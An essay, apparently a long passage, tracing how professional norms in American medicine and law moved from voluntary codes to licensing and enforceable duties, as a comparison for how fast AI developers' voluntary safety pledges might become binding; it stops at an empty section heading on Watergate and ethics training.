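# How Quickly Professional Norms Became Binding, and What That Implies for AI

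## What it means for a professional norm to become binding

Professional norms are the standards of conduct that people in an occupation expect of one another. For example, a physician should keep a patient's secrets, and an auditor should not sign accounts they believe are false. Most of these norms begin as advice. A norm becomes binding when an outside authority can punish a breach by professional discipline, a fine, an award of damages or the loss of the right to practise.

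In the United States, medicine, law, civil engineering and accounting each took decades to turn advice into binding rules. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) started much later. Several have published pledges about how they will test and release their models, and lawmakers have turned some of those pledges into legal duties. It is unclear whether the rest can become legal duties in time, because AI may change the world faster than the older professions changed their rules.

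A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Its arrival is hard to date, so forecasters tend to use narrower stand-ins, such as the year when machines can do almost any job as cheaply as a person. Forecasts range from a few years to many decades. If the shorter ones are right, transformative AI will arrive before norms could become binding at the pace they did in medicine or engineering.

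### Four steps from advice to law

A norm's move from voluntary to binding can be divided into four steps. A voluntary code is a written statement by a professional body of how its members should act. A licence is the legal permission a person needs to do the work. Mandatory training is education, supervised experience or an examination that the law requires of practitioners. An enforceable duty is a specific obligation that a court, board or regulator can apply to a person or firm.

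Licences and mandatory training control who can enter an occupation, while an enforceable duty controls what people do once they are in it. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, makes this distinction using a scheme that Wolfson and colleagues proposed in 1980. Input regulation requires people to qualify before they can practise. Output regulation leaves entry open, but an authority monitors practitioners' performance and can remove those who fall short. A state can have either without the other. It might set strict exams for engineers without inspecting their bridges, or let anyone build a bridge but punish the builder if it collapses.

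Training alone gives an authority very little power over the people who complete it. *How Do Credentials Differ?*, a chart from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists degrees as permanent, and licences and certifications as revocable for incompetence or unethical behaviour. A training requirement therefore becomes binding through the licence attached to it.

### Licence, certification and registration

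The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) distinguishes licensing, certification and registration by whether the rule protects a title and whether a person must comply before doing the work. A licence does both. Without one, nobody may practise medicine or use the title of physician. Certification protects only the title. Under the first accounting laws, anyone could examine a company's books for a living, but only someone who had qualified could use the title certified public accountant, or CPA. Registration doesn't protect a title, but it requires a person to get onto an official list before working, without having to prove any skill. Construction contractors commonly register by giving the state a name, an address and a description of their services.

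Statutes do not use these terms consistently. A "certified nurse aide" needs the certificate to work in a nursing home, so the National Governors Association counts it as a licence in that setting. The National Registry of Emergency Medical Technicians' *Legal Differences Between Certification and Licensure* describes the same problem in ambulance work, where many states call their licence a certification. Early engineering laws used "registration" for everything from title protection to full licensure. Dating each profession's first licence by the word in the statute will therefore produce some wrong dates.

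Licensing also suits some kinds of work better than others. Nebraska's official criteria call for a licence when four conditions hold: the work could do the public enough harm, practitioners are highly independent and hard to supervise, the scope of practice is easy to define, and the tasks are not mostly things ordinary people do for themselves. Engineers who work for a manufacturer seem to fail the condition about independence. *Specialization and Regulation* (Law and Kim, 2004) quotes a trade magazine, the *American Machinist*, which argued that engineers, unlike doctors and lawyers, did not need a code of ethics because few were independent consultants and their employers could judge their work. Most people who build frontier AI models are also employees.

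### A test of whether a norm binds

Whether a norm binds depends on who is punished for breaking it, who punishes them, and what exactly counts as the offence. For example, a hypothetical rule might require a second engineer to check the load calculations before a bridge opens. These details change as the rule moves through the four steps.

| Step | Who faces punishment | Who punishes | The offence | Does the checking rule bind? |
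|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code: an engineering society recommends second checks | Members of the society | The society, by reprimand or expulsion | Ignoring the code | No. An expelled engineer can go on designing bridges |
| Licence: the state reserves bridge design for licensed engineers | Anyone who designs bridges without a licence | A state board or a criminal court | Unlicensed work | No. A licensed engineer can skip the check |
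| Mandatory training: the state demands a course that covers second checks | Applicants and licensed engineers | The board, by refusing or suspending a licence | Missing the course | No. An engineer who took the course can skip the check |
| Enforceable duty: the state requires the second check itself | The engineer who signs the design, and perhaps the firm | The board, a court or a regulator | Approving a bridge without the check | Yes |

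At the second and third steps, the state requires engineers to hold a licence and take a course, but neither requirement obliges them to check a bridge. This difference is easy to miss in histories of the professions, because a licensing law looks like the moment when a profession's norms became law.

The middle steps do make it easier for a norm to become binding. A state that already has a list of licensed engineers and a board that can suspend them needs only one more rule to make second checks compulsory. Licensing can also help the courts. In a study of licensing laws from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, Law and Kim found that medical licensing increased the number of malpractice suits in state appeal courts. They suggest that licensing rules defined the standards of local practice more clearly, which made it easier for patients to sue successfully. That is plausible,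 though appealed cases are a small and unusual share of all lawsuits.

A voluntary code can have some force without any law behind it. *The development of self-regulation in four UK professional communities* (Lester, 2016) argues that how far practitioners must accept their profession's rules depends on whether they can make a living outside them. British conservators, who repair and preserve museum objects and other heritage, evidently can, since little more than 800 of roughly 3,500 held the qualified status that their main professional body awards. American physicians are under more pressure because employers value the private certificates that specialist boards award on top of the state licence. Even this pressure doesn't make a norm binding, because a practitioner can escape it by finding a less demanding employer or client, whereas losing a licence bars them from practising anywhere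 in the state.

### Which dates to count

There are several valid ways to measure how long a profession's norms took to become binding. Suppose a national society adopts a code in 1850, one state passes the first licensing law in 1880, the last state follows in 1920, and a board first revokes a licence for a breach of the code in 1935. The process took 30, 70 or 85 years, depending on which event counts as the end. The starting point could also be earlier, since local societies sometimes wrote codes before the national one did.

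For AI, the date of first real enforcement probably matters most, because a law that nobody enforces may change little, and enforcement can come long after the first statute. Law and Kim examined eleven occupations between 1880 and 1930 and found that licensing restricted entry into only four: architecture, dentistry, medicine and veterinary work. In the other seven, which included law and engineering, they concluded that the requirements were generally too weak or the boards too ineffective to keep people out. This is indirect evidence about enforcement, since a board could admit nearly every applicant and still discipline the worst practitioners, but it is a good reason not to assume that a norm became binding when the first statute passed. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, a study of the years 1870 to 2020, uses a database that separately records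 the year each licence first became law and, for some licences, later changes in the qualifications.

The answer also depends on which professions are chosen. Norms became binding in medicine, law, civil engineering and accounting, but in many occupations they never do. Lester estimates that the United Kingdom has about 400 professional groups and says the state has no interest in regulating most of them. An international conference of conservators drew up a basic code of practice in 1964, and fifty years later British conservators still had no legal protection for their title or their work. An average based only on the four professions where norms became binding will underestimate the wait for occupations in general.

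### The order of events

In *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, the sociologist Wilensky (1964) examined the histories of eighteen occupations and described a typical sequence by which an occupation becomes a profession. People begin to do the work full time. Training schools open, and universities take up the subject. Practitioners form local associations and then a national one, campaign for a licensing law, and finally adopt a formal code of ethics. Wilensky attributed departures from this sequence among newer occupations to struggles over power and status.

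Wilensky also thought that very few occupations would ever gain the authority of medicine or law. Looking back in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) explained that an occupation's claim to exclusive control of its work depends on the kind of knowledge the occupation has. If the knowledge is too general, lay people feel they already have it, and if it is too narrow, someone can reduce it to a routine.

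The code comes last in Wilensky's sequence but first in the four steps above, because his sequence is ordered by when things happened and the steps by how strongly a norm binds people. A profession can have compulsory admission rules before it has a national code, as American lawyers did.

In 1991 Andrew Abbott, another sociologist, tested the idea of a fixed order and found that the order varies. Carlhed's *The Rise of the Professional Field of Medicine in Sweden* lists the events Abbott considered, which included the founding of associations, control of workplaces, licensing, professional education and specialisation. Sweden's history is a notable variant. In 1663 the crown gave exclusive supervisory privileges to a physicians' association, the Collegium Medicum, when doctors still traced illness to an imbalance of fluids in the body. Swedish physicians did not form a scientific society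 until 1808, 145 years later.

One link in Wilensky's chain does have statistical support. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* reports that the founding of a state professional association significantly raised the probability that the state would regulate the occupation. Many economists believe that associations wanted these laws to shut out competitors. Law and Kim think the evidence from this period fits better with a need to protect customers who could not judge the quality of what they were buying, although they admit that the two explanations are hard to tell apart. They retell a story from 1952 in which a governor asked a trade's representatives which of the two they were after, and the spokesman said they wanted some of both.

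### Why the evidence is mainly American

In the United States, individual states license most occupations, so one profession can have up to fifty adoption dates, compared with one in a country with a single national law. By the middle of the twentieth century, according to Law and Kim, the states had more than 1,200 licensing statutes for at least 75 occupations. With this many adoption dates, researchers can estimate a hazard rate, the chance that a state adopts a law in a given year if it has not already done so. Law and Kim found that urbanisation and larger occupation size raised this rate.

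American professions also resemble AI developers in that private bodies often wrote the rules before the state did. Evetts, in *Similarities in Contexts and Theorizing*, contrasts an Anglo-American pattern, in which professional associations took charge of education, examination and licensing, with professionalisation from above, in which associations worked closely with government bureaucracies. Britain belongs to the Anglo-American group, but its outcomes have not always matched America's. The state has left engineering to the profession's voluntary systems, which it considers robust enough, Lester notes.

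The fifty dates are not independent of one another, however. In 1889 the US Supreme Court, in *Dent v. West Virginia*, upheld the state's power to require physicians to hold a licence. Physicians elsewhere then spent decades fighting for laws modelled on West Virginia's, according to the University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr*. The states that followed were copying a statute that had already survived its hardest legal challenge, so their dates are better evidence of how fast a rule spreads than of how long it takes to establish the first one.

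## Medicine: licensing boards, examinations and the closing of weak schools

American states had to set up medical licensing twice. After independence, many kept the colonial practice of letting medical societies decide who was a qualified physician. Thirteen states had some form of licensing by 1830, according to Sandvick (2008) in *Enforcing Medical Regulation in the United States 1875 to 1915*, but only two did by 1850.

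The early licences were weak. Their main benefit was the right to sue patients for unpaid bills, and such suits rarely succeeded, according to the historian James Mohr in a book excerpted by the University of Oregon. In his account, legislators set no criteria for a licence and refused to punish people who practised without one. Some states, however, do seem to have punished them. *Occupational Liberty and Licensing before the US Civil War* (Wright, 2025) describes laws that fined unlicensed practitioners, and *The History of the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2012) lists sixteen jurisdictions that repealed their penalties between 1826 and 1852, beginning with Illinois.

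Many physicians blamed the repeals on the politics of Andrew Jackson's era, when voters distrusted experts and monopolies. Mohr thinks legislators had a better reason: nobody could show that any one kind of physician got better results. Mainstream physicians, who called themselves "regulars", still bled and purged their patients. Homeopaths gave remedies so diluted that they had almost no active ingredient, and eclectics preferred herbs to the toxic minerals that regulars prescribed. Homeopaths had the better record in the epidemics of the 1840s and 1850s, so a legislature that reserved medicine for regulars would have had no good evidence that it was protecting anyone.

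### The code of 1847

Regular physicians founded the American Medical Association (AMA) in 1847, mainly to improve medical schools, and adopted a national code of ethics the same year. The *Code of Ethics* required physicians to keep patients' secrets even after treatment ended. It banned advertising, promises of "radical cures", patents on medicines or surgical instruments, and the sale of secret remedies. It also set obligations for patients, including "prompt and implicit" obedience to their physician's prescriptions.

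The clause on consultations, in which two physicians see a patient together, caused the most trouble. It barred regular physicians from consulting with anyone whose practice rested on an "exclusive dogma", which in effect meant homeopaths and other rivals.

The drafters knew they could enforce little, and wrote in the first article that a careless physician faced "no tribunal other than his own conscience". The AMA had some power over medical societies, because it admitted delegates only from those that adopted the code and expelled members who broke it. In 1870 it threatened to exclude the Massachusetts society unless the society removed several members who used irregular treatments. The society gave in after a bitter internal argument, and public sympathy went to the homeopaths. Massachusetts had no licensing law at the time, so expelled members kept the right to practise.

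The code probably delayed the licensing laws that the AMA wanted. Legislators who watched regulars and homeopaths attack each other often refused to license anyone, and the Texas constitution barred the law from preferring any school of medicine. Sandvick finds that early laws passed only where physicians were willing to compromise with their rivals. A voluntary code can therefore delay the law as well as prepare for it. Here, the rule that shielded regulars from competition made it harder to make the rest of the code binding.

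### How licensing returned

In 1870 almost no American physician held a licence. North Carolina had created a medical board in 1859, and Ohio and the Dakota Territory required physicians to register, but in most places anyone could open a practice. Fifteen states passed licensing or registration acts during the 1870s. This seems to have happened largely because regular physicians, homeopaths and eclectics found a common interest in keeping out everyone else. No single scandal or discovery prompted the laws, and better treatment can't be the main explanation, since scientific medicine had produced few results by then.

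Registration alone achieved very little. A physician showed a diploma to the county clerk, who had neither the time nor the knowledge to check it. One New Jersey clerk accepted a document in Russian, which he could not read. In 1879, Kansas instead gave licensing to three private medical societies, one for each main group of physicians. A court struck the law down because the state could not delegate its powers to a private body, and Kansas physicians waited more than twenty years for another licensing statute.

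Illinois passed a workable licensing law in 1877. It created a State Board of Health and gave physicians three ways to qualify: a diploma from a medical school in good standing, an examination, or ten years of practice in the state. The ten-year exemption protected some of the worst doctors in Illinois, but the bill's supporters accepted it to win the support of older practitioners. The board also licensed homeopaths and eclectics on the same terms as regular physicians, which removed the main objection that had defeated earlier bills.

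The board estimated that nearly 3,600 physicians had no medical degree when the act took effect. Within about a year, it reported that almost 1,400 of them had stopped practising or left the state. These figures measure who was practising, but not whether fewer patients died, which is much harder to establish.

By 1880 the board had begun revoking licences for unprofessional conduct, which it defined to include fraud, practising under a false name and deceptive advertising. It took much of this definition from the medical societies, which had long expelled members for similar offences. The board used the power sparingly. In ten years it received more than 2,000 complaints, including some unreliable ones from physicians about their competitors, and revoked 41 licences.

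In 1880 the Illinois board revoked the licence of Lucas Williams, a 24-year-old who advertised more than twenty years of experience. He kept practising through a company that he called a private dispensary, and appealed when a court convicted him. In 1885 an Illinois appeal court ruled that the board could check diplomas and examine applicants but could not revoke a graduate's certificate, because its power was "exhausted and forever gone" once it had issued one. The legislature passed a new act in 1887 that spelled out the board's powers and let physicians appeal to the governor. The board's conduct rules therefore lacked a secure legal basis until ten years after the first statute, though it had been punishing people under them for most of that time.

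Other states were slower to regulate physicians' conduct than their entry to the profession. Sandvick counts nine states with a code of ethics for physicians before 1890 and twenty-four more that adopted one during the 1890s. Oregon's law of 1895 allowed its board to revoke a licence for betraying a professional secret, 48 years after the AMA had made secrecy part of its code. The scope of the duty was still disputed. The Montana physician Edwin Kellogg lost his licence in 1893 partly because he refused to name a patient who had miscarried, and a court ruled that his silence was not dishonourable.

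Oregon also shows how one state's law put pressure on others. By 1889, strict enforcement in places like Illinois had pushed many practitioners who could not qualify for a license into Oregon, and the state's physicians wanted them out. The physicians got a licensing act that year, after campaigning for about twenty-five years and paying a legislator $200 from a "corruption fund" to introduce and promote the bill.

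### The Supreme Court and the disreputable diploma

West Virginia's law of 1882 offered the same three routes to a licence as the Illinois act. Anyone who practised without a licence faced a fine of $50 to $500, up to a year in jail, or both. The Neal Museum's *James Reeves and the Professionalization of Medicine* (2024) gives much of the credit for the law and its enforcement to Reeves, a West Virginian who campaigned for strict licensing.

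A physician named Dent, who had practised in Newburg since 1876, challenged the law. It counted only practice before March 1881, so he was about five years short of the ten he needed to qualify by experience. He had a diploma from an eclectic college in Cincinnati, but the board did not consider the college reputable and refused the diploma. A jury convicted him of unlicensed practice and the judge fined him $50. Dent argued that his profession was a kind of property, and that the state had taken it without due process of law.

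Justice Field rejected this argument in 1889, in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Dent v. West Virginia*. Field wrote that a state could demand whatever qualifications it thought necessary, as long as they suited the profession and people could meet them by reasonable study. He reasoned that anyone might need a physician but few people can judge a physician's skill, so patients have to rely on the licence. He added that states could impose further conditions on practising physicians as medical knowledge advanced.

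Illinois had already combined educational standards with criminal penalties and driven out far more than a thousand practitioners, so Mohr's description of West Virginia's law as the first effective one in the country is debatable. Medical legislation was also spreading before *Dent*. By 1887, two years before the ruling, 39 states and territories had some kind of medical law, although 25 of those laws only provided for registering diplomas. The decision probably mattered more afterward, when states replaced registration with real licensing and applicants who had been turned down sued the new boards. By 1900 almost every state had some type of licensing law. By 1903 all but one state required every applicant to take an examination, though fifteen still accepted candidates without a medical degree.

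### How the Illinois board put pressure on schools

Dent lost his case because a board had a low opinion of his college. The Illinois board had been judging colleges in this way since 1877, and gradually began using these judgements to regulate schools over which it had no direct authority.

The Illinois act let the board accept diplomas only from schools "in good standing" and left the board to decide what the phrase meant. Applicants had submitted as many as 400 bogus diplomas, so the board first ruled that schools that sold degrees were not in good standing. It eventually identified 31 diploma mills and published their names around the country.

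The board next turned to schools that did teach, but badly. In 1882 it asked colleges to require at least three courses of lectures over three years and pressed them to set admission standards. By 1883 it had named 24 schools whose graduates could not get an Illinois licence, according to *The History of the Federation of State Medical Boards*, and other boards began to treat its list as authoritative. A college in another state could ignore Illinois, but its degree would then be worth less to students than a competitor's.

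The pressure grew as more states began judging schools in this way, and by 1887 seven were doing so. Oregon adopted the Illinois standard, and in 1891 it refused to accept the diploma of William Barmore, a graduate of the University of Cincinnati, because his course had lasted only two short terms. Barmore took the state examination instead and scored 15%, when the pass mark was 75%. By 1896 the Illinois board was sending inspectors into colleges. It refused to recognise Dunham Medical College in Chicago for having too few clinical facilities.

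| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians practising in Illinois | About 7,400 (1877) | 6,135 (1887) |
| Share of them with a medical degree | 48.6% (1877) | 89.2% (1887) |
| Medical schools requiring three courses of lectures | 22 (1882) | 64 (1890) |
| Medical schools with meaningful admission standards | 45 (1882) | 124 (1890) |

These numbers come from the board's own reports, which Sandvick compiled, and some schools would presumably have improved without the board. The numbers also measure course length and the existence of rules, which a bad school could satisfy on paper. Sandvick judges that the worst schools were still awful at the end of the century.

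### Flexner and the boards

The AMA wanted better schools from the beginning, and the first committee it created was on medical education. But the committee's standards remained "largely theoretical", according to the association's own newspaper, American Medical News (2004). States issued the licences, and the AMA had no working relationship with most state and county societies.

In 1904 the AMA tried again and created a Council on Medical Education. The council published standards in 1905 that included schooling before medical college and five years of training. It began inspecting schools in 1906, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). There were 160 medical schools that year, and an AMA study concluded that many were worthless. Some had no proper laboratories, and teaching medicine well had come to cost more than students could pay in fees.

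The council could not close any of these schools. *Medical specialty certification in the United States* (Fisher and Schloss, 2016) recounts that in 1908 the council asked the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching to survey them, to hasten the end of those that fell short. The foundation gave the job to Abraham Flexner, an educator who was not a physician. His report, *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (Flexner, 1910), set out what he thought a medical education should rest on and compared it with what the schools provided. His conclusions were not especially new, but he explained them clearly and newspapers reported them widely.

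Flexner thought reform would take the state boards as well as publicity. He called the boards "the instruments through which the reconstruction of medical education will be largely effected", although he also thought they were too political, poorly funded and too friendly with local schools. Their examinations were so easy that a board could satisfy a statute while keeping out hardly anyone. Pass rates of 80 to 90% were common, and graduates of the worst school in Chicago got the best results on the Illinois test.

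In February 1911 Flexner took his case to the boards' annual meeting. He argued that "the power to examine is the power to destroy", according to *National Confederation of State Medical Examining and Licensing Boards*, a report of the meeting published that April.

He urged the boards to set practical examinations, to insist on proper schooding before medical college, and to refuse recognition to unfit schools. According to the 1911 report, the delegates adopted all three recommendations and noted that they had often discussed the same ideas before. The confederation could not bind any state, but its members ran boards that had the power to enforce these standards. Once a board refused to recognise a school, the school's graduates could not get a licence in that state, and a school that depended on fees could not survive long without students.

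Flexner surveyed 155 medical schools, and Fisher and Schloss report that only 66 eventually remained. According to AMA figures in TIME's *Medicine*, the number of medical students fell from 28,142 in 1904 to 12,930 in 1919, while the share in better-equipped colleges rose from 4% to 88%. The number of students in better-equipped colleges therefore grew about tenfold, from roughly 1,100 to 11,400, even though total enrolment more than halved.

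Flexner's report probably sped up a decline that had already begun, but it is hard to say by how much. Weak schools were struggling to pay for laboratories before it appeared, and state boards had been raising their requirements for almost thirty years.

### Who paid for higher standards

The closures fell heavily on Black medical students, whom most other schools excluded. Flexner recommended that only two Black medical schools, Howard and Meharry, stay open, and by 1923 they were the only two left. *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates* (Campbell, Corral and colleagues, 2020) lists thirteen that closed. Most of the very small ones had closed before 1910, for lack of money and students. A rule requiring medical students to have a four-year high school diploma had also been reducing enrolment since 1906, because segregation kept many Black students from getting one.

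Five of the historically Black medical schools in Flexner's report closed between 1910 and 1923. Campbell and colleagues estimate that they could have trained between 27,773 and 35,315 more physicians by 2019. This projection is generous because it assumes that each school would have grown to 100 graduates a year, when the five together had averaged about 30. The estimate falls to between 10,587 and 13,403 if it assumes that only the two schools that outlasted the report by several years had survived. Even the lower figure is a large loss, given that Black students made up 2% of American medical students in 1968.

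Licensing also hurt midwives, who competed at lower prices with the physicians who filled the boards. In Ohio, 30 of the board's 56 prosecutions in 1914 were for illegal midwifery. Massachusetts convicted the midwife Hanna Porn in 1905 and tried her nine more times before she died in 1913. These cases are good evidence that the licensing laws had become binding, but they also show that a profession can use such laws against its competitors.

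### Consent to medical research

The rule that researchers must get their subjects' consent became binding much later, and licensing had little to do with it. In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted German physicians and officials who had carried out brutal experiments on prisoners. Their judgment included ten principles for research on human beings, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first required the subject's voluntary consent. No American legislature adopted the code, so a researcher in the United States could ignore it without penalty.

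The US Public Health Service was then fifteen years into a study of untreated syphilis in around 400 Black men near Tuskegee, Alabama. The researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood". They kept withholding effective treatment after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s.

Some narrower rules arrived in the meantime. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress required consent in trials of new drugs but left physicians wide exceptions. In 1966 the Public Health Service told institutions that received its grants to have a committee review research on human subjects. That policy did not stop the service's own Tuskegee study, and in 1969 a panel convened by the service recommended that the study continue.

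In July 1972 the Associated Press reporter Jean Heller exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study, using information from Peter Buxtun, a former Public Health Service employee who had objected to the study for years. The government ended the study within months, the Senate held hearings in 1973, and President Nixon signed the National Research Act in July 1974. The Act came 27 years after the Nuremberg Code but less than two years after the exposure. Tuskegee was a trigger, an event after which a stalled rule passes quickly. Nineteenth-century medical licensing had no comparable event.

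The act created a national commission to work out ethical principles for research. It also required institutions seeking federal health funding for human research to have a review board examine each study before it began. Institutions that failed to comply risked losing their grants. Researchers who took no federal money and whose work did not fall under the drug laws remained largely outside the system.

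## Law: courts that turned an advisory code into rules of discipline

Law developed in the opposite order from medicine, where a national code came decades before effective licensing. Courts had controlled who could practise before them since colonial times, but bar associations wrote their first codes only in the late nineteenth century. Judges could therefore punish lawyers long before they had a written standard to apply.

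### Admission and disbarment before the codes

A lawyer is an officer of the court, which means that a court grants the right to practise and can withdraw it for misconduct. As early as 1701, lawyers in Massachusetts swore to be faithful to the courts as well as to their clients, according to Ariens's *Lawyers, Professionalism, and Rules of Ethics*. Until the 1830s, a complaint against a lawyer usually alleged dishonourable behaviour, and the main evidence was his reputation among other lawyers. From the 1840s, the test was whether he had acted against his own conscience. Other lawyers could hardly tell whether he had, so in practice he risked disbarment mainly if he broke the law. Courts heard few complaints against lawyers under either test.

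In the mid-nineteenth century, several states made it much easier to become a lawyer, as part of the same movement that repealed medical licensing laws. New Hampshire in 1842 and Maine in 1843 opened the bar to citizens of good moral character, whether or not they had studied law. Indiana's constitution of 1851 gave every voter of good moral character the right to practise, and the clause survived until the 1930s.

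Legislatures and constitutional conventions made these changes, and judges mostly tolerated them. The Minnesota Supreme Court wrote in *In Re Disbarment of John D. Greathouse* (1933) that the power to admit lawyers belonged to the courts alone, but that they had "generously acquiesced" in reasonable laws about qualifications to avoid friction.

Judges could still disbar dishonest lawyers in states that had made admission to the bar easier. In medicine, by contrast, once a state repealed its licensing law, no official could take away a bad physician's right to practise.

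### Why the early codes were only advice

The first codes grew out of books of moral advice. The American Bar Association (ABA) adopted its Canons of Professional Ethics on August 27, 1908, and based them mainly on a code that Alabama's bar association had adopted in 1887, according to the *Preface* to the ABA's current rules. The Alabama code borrowed from lectures that Judge George Sharswood published in 1854 and from fifty resolutions that David Hoffman wrote for law students in 1836.

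Some of this advice was never suitable for enforcement. *Post-Watergate* (Rigertas, 2012) gives an example from Hoffman, who told lawyers not to argue that a creditor had sued too late if the client knew he owed the money and had no other defence. The law allowed the lateness defence, so a court could hardly punish a lawyer for using it.

Ariens writes that Alabama's 57 rules were meant to guide lawyers unsure of their duty, and that the Canons mostly followed them. About a dozen bar associations had a code by 1907, and most state associations had adopted the Canons by the mid-1920s. But these associations were largely voluntary, and a lawyer who ignored their advice could stay outside them. *Work in Progress*, in the ABA Journal, explains that the ABA has always left lawyer discipline to state supreme courts and the agencies they designate.

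The Canons' wording was another obstacle. The Pennsylvania Disciplinary Board's *Evolving Guidance* calls them a loose set of 32 rules and recommendations, many of which told lawyers what they "should" do. Canon 11 covered clients' money in 39 words, while Pennsylvania's current rule on the subject has 2,871. The canon told lawyers to report such money promptly and not to mix it with their own without the client's consent, but it set no deadline for handing the money over and didn't require lawyers to keep records.

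Vague wording can't be the whole explanation. Canons 27 and 28 were fairly specific in condemning lawyers who sent agents to find injured people and sign them up as clients, yet Minnesota's highest court hesitated for years over whether to punish lawyers for it. Pennsylvania's courts, by contrast, based discipline on the Canons for nearly sixty years despite their wording. How much a canon could hurt a lawyer seems to have depended largely on how much authority the judges in his state were willing to give it.

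### How Minnesota made the codes binding

Minnesota's bar association had adopted the ABA's Canons by 1931, but the state's supreme court had not. That year the Minnesota Supreme Court (1931) disbarred William Fitz Gibbons, who had squandered money he held as guardian for incapacitated former servicemen. A referee had also found him guilty of violating Canon 27. The court declined to decide "what, if any, discipline" that violation deserved, because squandering the money was reason enough to disbar him.

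In March 1931 Minnesota's state bar association asked the court to adopt rules of conduct for lawyers, including a ban on soliciting business. The court refused in May 1932. It reasoned that the state's lawyers already accepted the Canons as their standard, and that it needed no further rules to discipline anyone who solicited unethically.

John Greathouse's case tested that claim the following year. Greathouse, a Minneapolis lawyer, had paid laymen to find accident victims until the legislature outlawed the practice in 1929. He then hired four or five lawyers to do the same job for a third of his fee. Garages and newspaper reporters told his office about accidents, and some reporters received $10 to $15 for it. His staff carried printed contracts to hospitals, and relatives sometimes signed them while the injured person was unconscious. Nobody accused Greathouse of cheating his clients,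 who were generally satisfied. His counsel argued that a lawyer who is honest with his clients is by definition ethical.

The court rejected this argument. It conceded that the Canons lacked "the binding force of a statute" and called them a commendable guide, but held that it had inherent power to discipline lawyers who brought the profession into disrepute. It censured Greathouse but let him keep his licence, partly because other lawyers had been doing the same thing for years without punishment. It warned that any lawyer who ran such a system in future should expect disbarment. Justice Stone thought this too lenient and would have suspended Greathouse until he showed that he had stopped.

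The ban on organised solicitation became binding in Minnesota in 1933, 25 years after the ABA wrote it down, through a court precedent rather than a rule. The court wanted to protect public confidence in the courts, but it also complained that city firms were taking cases that "geographically" belonged to country lawyers.

Each such precedent covered only one practice, and lawyers could easily remain ignorant of the rest of the code. Ithamar Tracy began practising in Minnesota in 1918 and did not know the Canons existed until 1931, when the chairman of the bar association's ethics committee handed him a copy. The Minnesota Supreme Court disbarred him for soliciting indebted workers and exploiting them as clients (*In re Disbarment of Tracy*, 1936). In the same decision, the court struck down a statute that set a two-year limit on bringing disciplinary cases, ruling that the legislature had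 no authority to limit a judicial power.

In 1955 the court finally issued an order that made the Canons binding in disciplinary cases. It did not need a new statute, because it had always claimed the power to do so. The later codes became binding in the same way, but much faster.

| ABA text | ABA adoption | Minnesota order | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canons of Professional Ethics | 1908 | 1955 | 47 years |
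| Model Code of Professional Responsibility | 1969 | 1970 | 1 year |
| Model Rules of Professional Conduct | 1983 | 1985 | 2 years |

Minnesota's rules took effect on September 1, 1985 (Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes, *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct*). The court has kept revising them, most recently in May 2026 (Minnesota Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board, *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct*).

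These dates suggest that revisions spread quickly once a court has a way to adopt and enforce a code. But the text had also changed. The Model Code separated "Ethical Considerations", which lawyers should aim for, from "Disciplinary Rules", which they had to obey. The Disciplinary Rules on clients' money required separate accounts, records and prompt payment. A court could adopt these as enforceable rules almost unchanged, whereas it would have had to rewrite the Canons first. Minnesota's history alone can't show whether the court's experience or the better drafting did more to shorten the wait.

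The 47-year figure measures the time until the whole code became binding, but the court was already punishing lawyers in 1933 for conduct the Canons condemned.

### States that took longer

Minnesota was one of many states that adopted the Model Code quickly. Pennsylvania also did so in 1970, and most states had made it law by 1972, according to Ariens.

Yet many of these states were poor at enforcing any code. In 1970 an ABA committee under the retired Supreme Court justice Tom Clark reported a "scandalous situation" in lawyer discipline. *Watergate and the Law Schools* (Weckstein, 1975) quotes the committee's finding that discipline was "practically non-existent in many jurisdictions" and that many agencies had little power to act. Pennsylvania's Disciplinary Board began work only in 1972, two years after the state adopted the code. Until then, local bar associations started many of the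 disciplinary cases and county courts heard most of them. The Model Code spread quickly because courts could adopt it by order, but effective enforcement often came later.

The Model Rules of 1983 spread more slowly. According to the dates in the American Bar Association's *Jurisdictions That Have Adopted the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2018), Minnesota was the fourth state to adopt them. Half the states had adopted them by December 1987, a little over four years after the ABA did. Thirteen states took more than ten years. New York adopted the rules in December 2008 and Maine in February 2009, and California was still not on the list in March 2018.

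This fits poorly with the idea that existing machinery makes revisions fast, because states had better machinery in 1983 than in 1969. The most likely explanation is that most states already had an enforceable code, so a court that delayed adopting the new one left no gap in the law. New York fits this explanation. Its new rules took effect in April 2009, but Steven Krane, who chaired the state bar committee behind them, said in the ABA Journal's *New York Makes Itself a 'Model' State* that they were largely "the New York code renumbered". The courts had rejected most of the substantive changes the state bar had proposed.

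California was even slower to adopt the format of the ABA's Model Rules, taking 35 years, but its lawyers were bound by the state's own rules throughout. Its supreme court approved a first set that took effect in May 1928, 27 years before Minnesota's order, according to the State Bar of California's *Previous Rules of Professional Conduct*. The first complete revision came in 1975. In 2018 the court approved 69 new rules in the ABA's format, which took effect on November 1. The State Bar of California's *The State Bar will implement nearly 70 new Rules of Professional Conduct* called this the first overhaul in nearly thirty years.

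A court that already controls a profession's rules can adopt a revision within a year or two, but it may see no need to, so the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Minnesota's dates suggest. A court may also change the revision's content. In 2009 all the states had a rule on clients' secrets, but the rules differed on what a lawyer should do when breaking a confidence could prevent someone's death or injury. A member of the ABA's ethics committee told the ABA Journal that 33 states allowed disclosure, 14 required it and four prohibited it.

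### Watergate and compulsory ethics training

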